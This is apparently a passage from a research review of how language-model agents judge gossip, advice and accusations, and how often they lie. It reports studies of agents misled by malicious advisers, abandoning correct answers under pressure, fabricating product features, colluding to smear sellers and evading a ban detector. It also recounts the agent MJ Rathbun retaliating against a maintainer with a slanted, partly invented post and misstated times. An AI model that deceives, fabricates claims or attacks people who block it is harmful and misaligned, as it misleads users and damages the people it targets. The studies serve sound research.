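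Both follow from two rates. If *H* is the share of true reports that the listener accepts and *F* is the share of false ones,

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

bias = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. For example, *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(80%) is about 0.84.

Suppose one listener accepts 80% of true reports and 60% of false ones. Its sensitivity is 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59 and its bias is −0.55. A second listener accepts 50% of true reports and 27% of false ones. Its sensitivity is 0.61 and its bias is 0.31, so it is much more reluctant to accept reports but only slightly better at telling true ones from false ones.

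A listener's wariness still matters to the agents being accused. Of the 270 accusations in the earlier worked example, 90 were true. The first listener would believe 72 of the true accusations and 108 of the false ones, while the second would believe 45 and about 49. The second listener therefore spares about 59 more innocent agents but misses 27 more defectors. Reducing both kinds of error at once requires higher sensitivity, which a listener cannot achieve without some evidence about the report or its source.

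### Bad advice that agents could recognize

Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether agents could tell good advice from bad when the adviser's motive was hidden. The first version of the study, from February, used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto goal squares and can get them permanently stuck. One language model played and another advised it. The adviser had a correct solution and was told either to help the player or to make it fail. In a third condition, the adviser was malicious and the player knew that it might be.

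The five models were GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1. Models that were good at the puzzle did not always notice they were being misled, despite the warning. Models used more tokens to reason about malicious advice than about helpful advice, even when they followed the malicious advice.

The study's vigilance score adds a point when a player ignores bad advice or benefits from good advice, and subtracts one for the opposite. Robinson and colleagues excluded trials in which the player would have reached the adviser's goal anyway, so that the score would not reward players for ignoring everyone. But it still rewards players who do this if they are skilled enough. GPT-5 solved every puzzle without help, so it could have earned a perfect score by ignoring all advice.

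A later version replaced the puzzle with three more realistic tasks (web navigation, online shopping and merging code) and tested six newer models. Malicious advisers could mislead these models too. Yet when asked to rate the situation the advice would lead to, from −1 to 1, the models gave an average of −0.47 for malicious advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. They could recognize bad advice but often didn't assess it before acting. Robinson and colleagues call this naive trust and suggest it may come from training that rewards models for satisfying users.

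They tried two remedies. One was a prompt saying that the advice might be helpful or manipulative, and that the agent should follow it only if it seemed correct. The other, a "vigilance harness", splits the decision into separate steps:

1. One query extracts the recommended action from the advice.
2. A second query rates where that action would lead, without seeing the adviser's arguments.
3. A third query chooses an action without seeing the advice at all.
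4. A formula updates a trust score for the adviser. If the two actions differ, the agent follows the advice only when this score exceeds its own estimated success rate at the task.

The prompt raised success by 18.1 percentage points under malicious advice and lowered it by 15.6 points under helpful advice. The gain and loss were similar in size, as one would expect if the prompt mainly made agents more suspicious. The harness raised success by 36.4 points under malicious advice and lowered it by 17.2 points under helpful advice. Its gain was about twice its loss, which suggests that it also helped agents tell good advice from bad.

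The harness's formula helps explain the loss. Suppose an agent working on its own succeeds 80% of the time, and its trust in the adviser starts at 0.5. With the study's settings and the average rating for helpful advice, it would take six good recommendations to raise trust above 0.8. Until then, the agent would ignore the adviser whenever they disagreed.

These results concern advice about a task that the agent could see. The harness works because a model can look at the web page or code and judge the recommended action without relying on the adviser. If a gossiper says that a supplier cheated someone last week, the model has nothing comparable to rate in the second query. The method would work for gossip only if the listener had records of the supplier's conduct, or could at least test the supplier with a small order.

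### Corrections and false corrections

In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) measured sensitivity and bias directly. They asked seven models questions in subjects such as law, health, science and mathematics, and kept only the questions that a model answered consistently. A simulated user then disputed each answer, pushing for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the right answer if it had been wrong. The user's wording was the same in both cases and never included an argument.

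Some users only disagreed, while others claimed expertise, cited a textbook or kept repeating the answer they wanted. The textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, but the models could not consult them. The table shows how often each model gave in to plain disagreement and to a citation. The figures for plain disagreement include some users who also stated an occupation.

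| Model | Disagreement: wrong user | Disagreement: right user | Sensitivity | Citation: wrong user | Citation: right user | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% | 40% | 1.63 | 14% | 70% | 1.58 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% | 46% | 1.64 | 14% | 67% | 1.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% | 79% | 0.68 | 97% | 93% | −0.45 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% | 83% | 0.89 | 78% | 86% | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% | 84% | 0.85 | 81% | 91% | 0.44 |
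| Ministral 3 3B | 74% | 90% | 0.62 | 74% | 86% | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 99% | 0.11 | 96% | 98% | 0.27 |

Citations made five of the seven models more likely to give in, and made DeepSeek and the three Ministral models less discerning. DeepSeek abandoned 97% of its correct answers when the user named a book that did not exist. The GPT-6 models stayed discerning, although they still changed their answers more often after an invented citation than after plain disagreement. They may have recognized the real textbooks, which would have helped them tell the two kinds of user apart.

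More forceful wording made little difference. Every kind of message varied in strength. Claims of expertise, for example, ranged from working in the field to being one of its recognized authorities. Stronger messages reliably increased concessions only in Ministral 14B, and reduced them in both GPT-6 models. Basta and colleagues conclude that agents were moved most by claims they could not verify, such as citations and credentials. Repetition was an exception, since GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro abandoned 25% and 21% of their correct answers when the user kept repeating the wrong one, compared with 14% after a citation. Some of this difference may be because repetition could continue for five turns and the other messages for only three.

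The researchers also tested an instruction to treat insistence and claimed expertise as reasons to re-check an answer, but to change it only if the check or a specific argument supported the change. When users claimed expertise, the instruction reduced GPT-6 Luna's concessions to wrong users from 7% to 1%, but also reduced its concessions to right users from 61% to 32%. Llama's concessions fell from 97% to 11% for wrong users and from 99% to 38% for right users. Of the three models that received the instruction, only Llama became more discerning overall. Part of its improvement may be an artefact, because discernment is hard to measure in a model that gives in to almost everyone. Like the warning about manipulative advice, the instruction mainly made models more suspicious.

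These sensitivity figures are probably too optimistic for an agent hearing gossip. A model can work through a disputed question again and may find its mistake, but an agent that has never dealt with the target has no earlier answer to re-examine. The bias figures may not apply to gossip either, because a model may defer less to another agent than to a user.

### A record that settles the matter

In a second experiment by Basta and colleagues, the seven models acted as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Users without that confirmation applied similar pressure, including claims of authority and citations. Six of the models rarely or never changed the address for these users.

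Five models never made the change or claimed to have made it in 960 such conversations each. They included DeepSeek and Llama, which had readily abandoned correct answers. Ministral 3B broke the rule in 58 of the 672 conversations that the researchers kept after checking its behaviour without pressure. Of those 58, 45 followed a claim of authority. Ministral 8B rarely broke the rule, but it wrongly refused half of the verified users and falsely told a fifth of them that it had made a change.

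This task is closer to following a rule for handling gossip, such as refusing to deal with a supplier only if a payment record confirms the alleged default. The result suggests that agents may follow such a rule even when they are poor at judging claims. But the experiment used only one kind of request, and the policy stated exactly which evidence counted. The result would carry over to gossip only if the record covered the alleged conduct and the gossiper could not edit it the way a researcher edited the rules that Ash enforced.

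Checking may also discourage people from lying. In the experiment by Samu and Takács, students gossiped more negatively about rivals. When competition was low and listeners could ask for a second report, the researchers detected no dishonesty about rivals, but this benefit disappeared when competition was high.

### Whether agents consider the speaker's motive

If a listener cannot check a report, the gossiper's motive may be the best available evidence of whether it is true. RepuNet's credibility rating did not account for motive, and in both main studies above, the listener had to guess what the speaker wanted.

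Robinson and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (2025), in which models drew conclusions from sources with different incentives and intentions. In controlled settings where the motives were set out clearly, the models' conclusions correlated strongly (above 0.8) with those of an ideal reasoner that took motives into account. They matched the ideal reasoner's conclusions much less closely when the models judged real affiliate advertising from YouTube videos.

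An obvious inducement can also make agents more cautious. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), agents made audit judgements while an audit partner or a company's chief financial officer pressed them to change an estimate. Adding an inducement to the message, such as a hint of future employment from the financial officer, made agents move less in the direction the sender wanted than adding harmless filler of the same length. It also made them 41 percentage points more likely to escalate the matter to someone else. However, the experiment concerns pressure over a number, and the message exposed the sender's interest, which a rival spreading a false accusation would have good reason to conceal.

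In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a model estimates a value from several sources, and the prompt either discloses or withholds each source's conflict of interest. With the other factors, this makes 2,304 combinations. This design could separate the effect of a source's motive from the effect of its message, but the study's main comparison concerns how plausibly a source presents its claim. The sources also offer evidence for an estimate and do not accuse a third party of misconduct.

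No experiment with language-model agents appears to have varied a gossiper's interest in the target and measured how far listeners believed the report. Experiments with people have varied such interests. One study in *Nasty and Noble Notes* made the gossiper's payoff depend on either the receiver or the target, and 84.7% of what gossipers then said was true. Peters and Fonseca tested listeners instead, using a game, and found that they discounted reports from competitors.

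A test could give agents the same true and false reports from a friend of the target, a rival and a neutral party. A listener that understood motives would discount the rival's accusations but give extra weight to its praise, because praising the target goes against the rival's interest, whereas a listener that simply distrusted the rival would discount both.

### How an accusation loses its warning label

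A listener can consider a speaker's doubts or motives only if it receives them with the report. If agent A invents a complaint about a supplier, D, to take business from it, a listener that receives only the complaint cannot consider A's motive.

1. A tells agent B: "A customer says D kept a deposit. I haven't confirmed it." The hedge protects A if the story falls apart.
2. B believes A's account of the customer and saves a shorter note: "D kept a customer's deposit."
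3. Agent C later asks B about D. B answers from its note, and C saves the answer as "D keeps deposits." When D next offers C a contract, C refuses.

B and C did not lie, but C now has a flat accusation from an honest agent and no way to consider A's motive.

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured this kind of loss for a different claim, that someone had authorized an action. Each claim started with an "unverified" label. Hu had ordinary language models summarize the claims or shorten them for storage, without instructing them to mislead. In 60 summaries, the models stated the unverified claim as fact 10 to 13% of the time. In 250 memory notes, they did so 36 to 90% of the time, depending on the model.

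In the example, B and C each save a note. If each note independently loses the warning at these rates, the warning survives both notes 41% of the time with the best of the five models that wrote memory notes and 1% of the time with the worst. This is only an illustration, because Hu measured the loss over one note and agents could treat accusations differently.

Losing the label affected decisions. Hu asked 11 models, including the five that had written the memory notes, to approve or refuse risky actions, with and without the label and the name of the agent making the claim. Five models approved far more actions without the label, with approval rising from 9% to 98% in one case. Most of the others approved most actions even when the claim was labelled, so preserving a warning helps only if the next reader takes it into account.

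Stating that nobody had checked a claim prompted more caution than only naming its source. One model approved 16% of actions when the note described the authorization as "unverified" and 87% when the note stated only that the requester had reported it. Agents may therefore be less cautious about gossip worded as "B says that D kept a deposit" than as "nobody has confirmed that D kept a deposit".

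The position of the warning also seemed to matter. A better summarizer kept words about the claim's status 98% of the time, yet two models still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions, compared with at most 4% when the original label was in place. The summaries often stated the authorization first and put the caveat at the end, where it was no longer clearly attached to the claim.

Even intact labels did not always help models tell safe requests from risky ones. One model refused every labelled request, safe or risky. After summarizing and shortening had weakened or removed the labels, it approved every safe request and 57% of the risky ones. Hu also explicitly told models to reject unverified authorization. With this instruction, two models no longer approved more risky actions when the label was missing. But the instruction widened the gap between unlabelled and labelled claims in a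 third model, and made a fourth approve far fewer safe requests.

Hu recommends storing a claim's verification status in a separate data field that stays attached to the claim, but did not build or test such a system. For gossip, the field could also identify the original witness and any evidence. This would help an agent that heard a complaint to accurately pass on what it knew, but it would not stop the agent that first made the complaint from inventing it and marking it as verified.

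### Weighting speakers by their record

A system can also give more weight to agents that have been right before. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to groups of agents that answer the same question and combine their answers. Relying on a good record alone is risky, because a malicious agent can earn trust and then abuse it. In one of the paper's examples, seven honest agents locate the centre of a circle correctly, and three malicious agents with high reputations all give the same wrong answer. If each honest agent has a weight of 1 and each malicious agent has a weight of 3, the wrong answer wins by 9 to 7.

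MiniRep therefore also assesses the current answers. It scores each answer on its agreement with the others and on a small language model's rating, and another component checks for signs of manipulation. It uses these results to adjust the weights agents earned on earlier tasks. MiniRep also limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model. It then selects seven of the ten agents, combines their answers, and updates each agent's record.

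Zhang and colleagues tested seven attacks, each with three malicious agents out of ten. In three attacks, the malicious agents coordinated on a wrong answer. In two others, they behaved well until they had built a reputation. In the last two, a malicious agent changed one small detail in an otherwise honest answer, such as an arithmetic operation. The table compares MiniRep with the best of seven other methods, including equal voting and four existing reputation systems. All figures are percentages, averaged over different groups of agents.

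| Task | Best alternative, no attack | MiniRep, no attack | Best alternative, attacked | MiniRep, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion labels, exact match | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
| Emotion labels, partial credit | 36.42 | 34.42 | 34.87 | 33.94 |
| Competition mathematics | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| Programming | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |

In mathematics, MiniRep beat every alternative in 84 of 112 attack conditions. Its average lead was almost the same with an attack (7.6 points) as without one (7.5), so the lead seems to come mostly from choosing better answers in general. On the other three measures, MiniRep's position relative to the best alternative improved by one to two points under attack, which is modest evidence that it resists manipulation.

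The attacks by agents that first build a reputation are the most relevant to gossip, since a liar with a good record was the hardest case for both RepuNet and ALIGN. In eight such tests on programming, MiniRep beat the best alternative five times, tied twice and lost once. It won by only one to three tasks out of 100. These attackers gave wrong answers repeatedly after gaining trust, whereas an agent that lied once about a single rival would leave much less evidence in its record.

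The tests replayed stored answers and skipped the debate, so no agent could persuade the others. MiniRep also relies on every agent being able to attempt the same task. Ten agents can each solve an equation, but only two may know whether a delivery arrived. If the other eight repeat one side's story, an agreement score could penalize the only witness who contradicts it. The limit on agents that share a model works only if the system knows which model each agent runs on. Zhang and colleagues expect a registry to provide this, which is easier to arrange on a managed platform than among strangers in an open market.

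## Whether agents lie about rivals to gain an advantage

A listener should discount a rival's accusation more if rivals lie often. In the model by Wu and colleagues, rivals have a motive to lie, and Samu and Takács found that students gossiped more negatively about their rivals, but language-model agents may behave differently.

A count of false accusations means little unless we know how they arose. A researcher may have told the agent to lie, or the rules of a game may permit lying or assign a role that can hardly win without it. An agent may also lie when nobody has asked it to and no rule invites it. Only these unprompted lies provide much evidence of how an ordinary trading agent would treat a competitor.

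Most experiments count false statements that agents make about their own plans or products, because these are easy to check. But an agent that bluffs about its next move might never invent misconduct by someone else.

### Declared attacks in a resource game

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, put 20 GPT-5-mini agents into a competitive game. Each agent holds industrial, green and military blocks. It can attack a neighbour with fewer military blocks and take some of that neighbour's productive capacity. Industry and excess military force use up a shared biosphere, and everyone loses if it runs out. Agents can win together by surviving to the last turn, or alone by eliminating all the others.

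In most runs, each agent told its neighbours whether it would attack on the next turn, and whom. The researchers compared about 18,700 of these declarations with what the agents then did. They counted three kinds of mismatch as lies. In a "bluff", the agent announced an attack and made none. In a "diversion", it named one target and attacked another. In a "backstab", it announced peace and attacked.

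False declarations rose from 44% when the prompt said nothing about lying to 65% when it explicitly allowed lying. Diversions doubled from 17% to 34% of declarations, while bluffs rose less. Backstabs stayed between about 0.4% and 2%.

The 44% figure probably overestimates deliberate lying. An agent declares its plan one turn ahead, then sees its neighbours' new holdings and declarations. If the intended target has since armed itself, calling off the attack is sensible, but it still counts as a bluff. The 21-point increase when agents were permitted to lie is better evidence of intent, because permission shouldn't make them change their minds more often for honest reasons. At least some of that increase was probably deliberate.

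Bhandary and colleagues infer from the low backstab rate that agents avoid outright betrayal. But that rate is a share of all declarations, and the relevant figure is the share of peace promises that agents broke. If agents promised peace in only 4% of declarations, a backstab rate of 2% would mean they broke half of those promises.

The researchers also tested a reputation record that showed each agent how often its neighbours' past declarations had matched their actions. The record reduced backstabs but left the overall lie rate about the same. The share of the biosphere left at the end still rose, from 40% to 54% when the prompt didn't mention lying and from 46% to 61% when it allowed lying. This may be because agents used the record to decide whose declarations to believe, but the study did not measure how neighbours reacted to individual declarations.

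### Promises that the agents did not choose

Agents in the resource game wrote their own declarations, but in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned the declarations so that every model faced the same choices. They told each model what it had "publicly announced" and what the other players, who existed only as announcements in the prompt, had announced. They then asked what it would actually do, with the instruction to maximize its own payoff.

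There were six games, each played once. In one, three players fish in a lake that collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. Suppose the model has promised to catch two and the others have promised to catch four each. If everyone keeps their word, the total is ten and nobody gets anything. If the model catches only one, it breaks its promise but earns a fish and saves the lake for the others.

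Shi and colleagues call a lie "win-win" if it benefits the liar without harming the group. A "selfish" lie benefits the liar but harms the group, an "altruistic" one helps the group without benefiting the liar, and a "sabotaging" one benefits neither. Models told a win-win lie in 73% of the situations that allowed one, and a selfish lie in 38% of the situations that allowed one. Models may therefore hold back somewhat when a lie would harm others, although the two opportunities arose mostly in different games.

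The table gives the share of promises that each model broke in groups of three to five. Another model, GPT-5.1, rated the reasoning behind each broken promise from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the reasoning never mentions the promise, 2 means it mentions the promise only as a fact, 3 means it acknowledges the change in neutral words, and 4 means it uses words such as "lie" or "break promise". A score of 5 means it considers secrecy, the chance that others will also deviate, or game theory. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

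| Model | Promises broken | Broken without mentioning the promise (score 1) | Broken with strategic reasoning (score 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 39% | 9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 83% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 45% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9% | 42% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 26% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 19% | 27% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 81% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.0% | 47% | 14% |
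| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 59% | 3% |

Agents broke 56.6% of their promises on average, but an agent can reach a rate like this without trying to deceive. Three of the games have two options and three have six, and the researchers tested every possible promise equally often. An agent that ignored its promises would break half of them in the two-option games and five-sixths in the six-option games, or 66.7% on average, which is exactly GPT-5-mini's rate. The model's reasoning rarely mentions the promise, so it seems to have worked out the best move and treated the promise as irrelevant.

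Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models broke promises without verbalized awareness of doing so. Whether this is right depends on which scores count as unaware. Most broken promises scored 1 in only three of the nine models, and 1 or 2 in only four. If a neutral acknowledgement also counts as unaware, the conclusion holds for all nine. The prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model may also have noticed the promise without mentioning it.

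High scores are not firm evidence of deceit either. In one example that scored 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it had announced a catch of zero to encourage the others to fish more. But the researchers had assigned that promise, so the model must have made up the motive afterwards. In another, the same model gave up its whole catch to keep the lake from collapsing.

This makes the experiment a useful baseline for how much weight models give to a commitment when only their payoff is at stake. It may overstate how often models would break promises they made themselves, and it did not let them comment on another player's conduct.

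### Accusations in Werewolf

Hidden-role games let players make false claims about others. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves. They know who the other wolves are, but the villagers don't. Each day the players talk and vote on whom to execute, and the wolves gain when the group executes a villager.

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) uses a version of Werewolf with two wolves and five players on the village side. One villager is the seer, who can learn other players' identities. Players can claim to be the seer and report findings, and both claims may be false. A wolf can therefore invent evidence against an innocent player as well as voice suspicion.

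Even a complete count of accusations against innocent players would include honest mistakes as well as lies. In this version, a wolf that accuses someone at random picks an innocent player five times out of six, knowing the accusation is false. A villager that accuses at random picks an innocent player four times out of six, but does so in good faith. To count lies, a researcher has to separate accusations by what the accuser knew, which is possible here because the game record contains every player's role.

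Earlier work has rarely measured how often an agent accuses another it knows to be innocent. Bhandary and colleagues describe *The Traitors*, a 2025 simulation by Curvo, as a study of how skill at deception outpaces skill at detecting it. According to Shi and colleagues, studies of this kind judge success by who wins or by how believable the story is.

The evidence is better on whether such accusations persuade listeners. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, generated 200 seven-player games and marked 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. They asked 40 open-weight models to take a villager's place and rate the accuser and the target before each message, from −3 (certainly a villager) to 3 (certainly a wolf). After the message, the models reported on a similar scale how far their view of each player had shifted.

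A direct accusation made the target look 0.98 points guiltier if the accuser was a villager and 0.74 points guiltier if it was a wolf. It also made the accuser look more innocent, by 0.51 points for a villager and 0.34 for a wolf. Accusing a villager therefore helped a wolf by raising suspicion of the villager and lowering suspicion of the wolf.

The next table shows how the target's standing changed after direct accusations and milder suspicions, depending on whether the listener already trusted the accuser.

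| Listener's earlier view of the accuser | Shift toward guilt, villager accusing | Shift toward guilt, wolf accusing |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Neutral | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Distrusted | 0.33 | 0.14 |

A trusted wolf was as persuasive as a trusted villager, a weakness that RepuNet and ALIGN share. Larger models handled distrusted accusers better. Among models with at least 30 billion parameters, an accusation from a distrusted wolf shifted suspicion slightly away from the target (−0.12) and toward the accuser (0.47). But when a trusted wolf made the accusation, the same models rated the target a full point guiltier.

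The shifts measure belief in more than lies, since a wolf can truthfully accuse its partner to look honest and a villager can be wrong without lying. None of the models had more than 120 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems. Yang, Wu and colleagues note that accusations are unusually frequent and prominent in Werewolf, which may make listeners more credulous than elsewhere.

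### Why a lying role is weak evidence

In the game Werewolf, a player who admits to being a wolf will probably lose. A model that lies in that role has understood the game, and more skilful lying shows better understanding. The other players know the rules and expect lies. People who bluff at poker don't necessarily cheat their customers, and a model may likewise lie in a game but not elsewhere.

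The games in the Werewolf study included no strategic advice, so nobody told the wolves how to lie, but their role gave them both a motive and permission to lie. In the resource game, permission alone raised the share of false declarations by about half, so results from a game that permits lying could greatly overstate how often agents lie elsewhere.

The villagers might be more informative, because their role does not require them to lie about rivals. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, players can stand for sheriff, an office whose holder sets the speaking order and has one and a half votes. A villager that invented evidence against another villager to win this office would hurt its own side, so even a few cases would suggest that competition for status can lead agents to make false accusations.

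Elimination games are closer to ordinary rivalry because players have no secret team to hide. *SocialGym* (2026) includes two, Survivor and Dead Last, in which players vote one another out. After a player publicly called for someone's removal, 65% of the other players' votes went to that person, compared with the 24% expected by chance. GPT-5-mini was the most persuasive model. After its first call against a player, 74% of the others' votes went to that player, who left the game 69% of the time.

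These figures may exaggerate the speaker's influence, since a shrewd player calls for removing someone who is already unpopular. A call to vote someone out is also not in itself a false report, since it may make no claim about the target's conduct. The games show how much an agent could gain by turning others against a rival, but researchers would have to check agents' stated reasons against the game record to find out whether they lie to do so.

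### Buyers told to smear honest sellers

In a market, a false bad review can take sales from a competitor. In *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025) simulated groups of agents that worked together to spread misinformation or commit fraud in online shopping. (They are not the team behind RepuNet.) The default set-up had 900 ordinary agents and 100 malicious ones, most of them running on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model.

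In the shopping simulation, the researchers prompted malicious buyers to help malicious sellers by giving those sellers' products high scores and good products low scores. Like ALIGN's scripted colluders, these buyers lied about third parties because they were told to. The malicious sellers could not criticize rivals, because their available actions covered only plans, prices and production costs.

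The study measured harm by how much ordinary buyers bought from the malicious sellers. Sales and profits were higher when the colluders imitated one another than when a leader gave them orders. Ren, Xie and colleagues attribute this to a wider variety of tactics. But the malicious buyers could also praise their allies and buy their products, so the results don't show how much the smears contributed. The study did not report how many low scores honest sellers received or how many sales they lost because of them.

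Buyers in the simulated shop could review only products they had bought, so a buyer had to pay an honest seller before giving that seller a false low score. Smears might be more common on a platform that let anyone post a review.

As one of several countermeasures, the researchers attached a warning to every product from a malicious seller halfway through a run, and those sellers' profits stopped growing. But the warnings were perfectly accurate because the researchers knew which sellers were malicious, which a real platform would not. The warnings also appeared on the malicious sellers' products rather than on the false reviews, so they did nothing to clear an honest seller's name.

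Banning suspected colluders helped less than these warnings. A detector based on GPT-4 reviewed agents' recent activity and was right 91% to 95% of the time. But one agent in ten was malicious at the start, so a detector that called every agent harmless would have been right about 90% of the time then. In the misinformation simulation, the detector caught a smaller share of malicious agents over time, because those that remained saw why others had been banned and became more subtle.

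### Merchants that invent features

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied merchant agents that nobody had told to lie. Each merchant saw some of its product's true features, along with its rivals' listings, and then wrote its own listing. A feature the merchant added counted as fabricated if the product's full record did not support it. All the false claims concerned the merchant's own product.

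Under competitive pressure, the merchants fabricated 63% to 80% of the features they added, even when instructed to be honest. Rewording the instruction did not reliably reduce fabrication. This is stronger evidence of a willingness to lie than lying in a game that permits it. However, some prompts urged merchants to win at all costs, so the agents were choosing between conflicting instructions. Fabrication was negligible when a merchant had a distinctive product and rose sharply when many merchants sold nearly identical products.

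The lies could give an advantage, since four language models acting as buyers usually preferred a listing with invented features to an honest listing for the same product. Gemma 3 27B, which did so least often, preferred the false listing 80% of the time when it contained one invented feature.

A platform usually can't check such claims, so Yang, Wang and colleagues designed a penalty based on complaints alone. If *D* is the rate of complaints against a seller and *r* is its rating, from 0 to 1, the seller's rating falls each round by

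*k*(1 + 3.6*r*) × max(0, *D* − 0.075),

where *k* sets the overall strength. Ratings also recover gradually over time. In the simulation, 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, so an honest seller normally stays below the 7.5% threshold and loses nothing. A complaint rate of 17.5% costs a seller 0.10*k* if its rating is near zero and 0.46*k* if its rating is perfect. The penalty rises with the rating because buyers scrutinize trusted sellers less and so report fewer of their lies.

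The penalty protected buyers because sellers with low ratings sold less. It did not by itself make the merchants more honest. The researchers compared four conditions:

1. Merchants faced no penalty and received no note.
2. Merchants faced no penalty but received a generic note asking them to reflect.
3. Merchants faced the penalty and received the generic note.
4. Merchants faced the penalty and, after a fall in their rating, received a note telling them to watch their reputation and sales and reconsider what they had recently changed.

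Fabrication was about the same in the first three conditions. In the fourth, when the merchants also kept the lesson in memory, the fabrication rate was 57 and 62 percentage points lower than in the second condition for the two models that fabricated most, and 17 and 34 points lower for the other two. Without memory, the merchants went back to inventing features whenever their ratings recovered.

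Yang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the merchants became honest out of self-interest and were not simply obeying the note, which never mentioned honesty. The experiment doesn't fully separate these explanations, because no group received the reputation note without the penalty. The note's wording alone might have caused some of the improvement. Giving the same note to merchants who faced no penalty would be awkward, since their ratings never fell, but a neutral version could ask them to review their latest changes.

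Malicious buyers could also use this penalty to harm honest sellers. Suppose some of an honest seller's customers work for a rival and always complain, while 5% of the rest complain by mistake. The complaint rate passes 7.5% once the rival's agents make up about 2.6% of the customers. After that, each extra false complaint harms the seller more if its rating is high. Yang, Wang and colleagues leave colluding merchants to future work.

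The same marketplace could test directly whether agents lie about rivals if merchants could comment on competing products. The researchers could check each criticism against the product's full record, as they already do with the merchants' own claims. They would also have to record what each merchant had seen of the rival's product, to separate guesses from lies. They could then compare merchants selling nearly identical goods with merchants that don't compete. If false criticism were common only among competitors, and no instruction or rule encouraged it, that would be good evidence that agents lie about rivals to gain an advantage.

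## The agent that published an attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a small piece of code to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, rejected it. A few hours later the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Nobody has admitted to ordering the attack. The merchant agents in the marketplace experiment invented features for their own products but had no way to attack anyone else, while this agent could publish on the open internet. Its target was a person rather than a competing agent, but he had blocked something it was trying to do.

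### From the refusal to the apology

Matplotlib's developers work on GitHub, a site where anyone can propose a change to a project's code by opening a "pull request". Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that coding agents had brought a surge of poor contributions. The maintainers therefore required any new code to involve a human who could show that they understood the change.

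The agent's code also addressed an issue (a public note of something to fix) that the maintainers had set aside for beginners. Shambaugh had found a faster way to combine arrays of numbers, measured the speedup and described the solution. He says this took him longer than making the change himself would have, but it gave newcomers an easy first task with a real result.

GitHub's timestamps give the order of events.

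| Time (UTC) | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 10 February, 23:54 | Opened the pull request |
| 11 February, 05:21 | Published *Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story*, after Shambaugh had closed the request |
| 11 February, 05:23 | Linked the post under the closed request, with a faulty address |
| 11 February, 05:30 | Posted the link again with the right address |
| 11 February, 05:38 | Published a second post about the dispute |
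| 11 February, 05:47 | Copied another project's code in order to work on it |

The agent's own account does not match these times. In its second post, *Two Hours of War*, the agent claims that only two hours passed between offering the code and the public battle (Rathbun, 2026). The attack came about five and a half hours after the request. The post's listed publication time is midnight, which looks like a default setting.

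In the same post, the agent listed its actions under the heading "Counterattack". It had used GitHub's command-line tool to look up Shambaugh's profile and past contributions, and found at least seven of his performance improvements that the project had accepted. According to Shambaugh, it also searched the wider internet for personal information about him and used this to argue that he was "better than this".

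The agent later apologized, both in the GitHub discussion and in a new post. According to Shambaugh, it did so within the same 59 hours of continuous activity in which it published the attack, so no later than the morning of 13 February. The attack stayed online, so a reader who followed a link to it could miss the apology.

### True, slanted, speculative and invented claims

The two posts contain claims of very different quality.

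| Claim | Kind | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Shambaugh closed the request because of who sent it | True | He wrote that the issue was for human contributors |
| He writes performance improvements himself | True | The agent found them in his public record |
| He decided that AI agents are not welcome | Slanted | The policy asks for a human who understands the code, and the issue was for beginners |
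| He was a hypocrite to accept his own 25% speedup and refuse the agent's 36% | Slanted | The 36% was his own measurement |
| He felt threatened and was protecting his "little fiefdom" | Speculative | The agent offered no evidence of his motives |
| Further details that Shambaugh does not specify | Invented, according to him | He says the attack presented hallucinated details as truth |

The agent's claim about speed was misleading, although the numbers were accurate. In *Two Hours of War*, the agent listed a 36% speedup as the result of its own work, with times of 20.63 and 13.18 microseconds. But in the note attached to its code, it had credited those times to the issue, where Shambaugh had published them. The agent was using Shambaugh's measurement of his own idea as proof that he had rejected work better than his. The issue also gave times for a second case, in which the gain was only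 24%, about the same as the 25% improvement that the agent cited against him.

The omissions matter as much. A reader who checked GitHub would have found the refusal, the stated reason and Shambaugh's accepted work, but would also have had to read the project's policy and the purpose of the issue to see why the comparison was unfair. The maintainers later decided that the speedup depended too much on the machine to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone. Because they decided this after the refusal, it does not make the agent's account of the refusal false.

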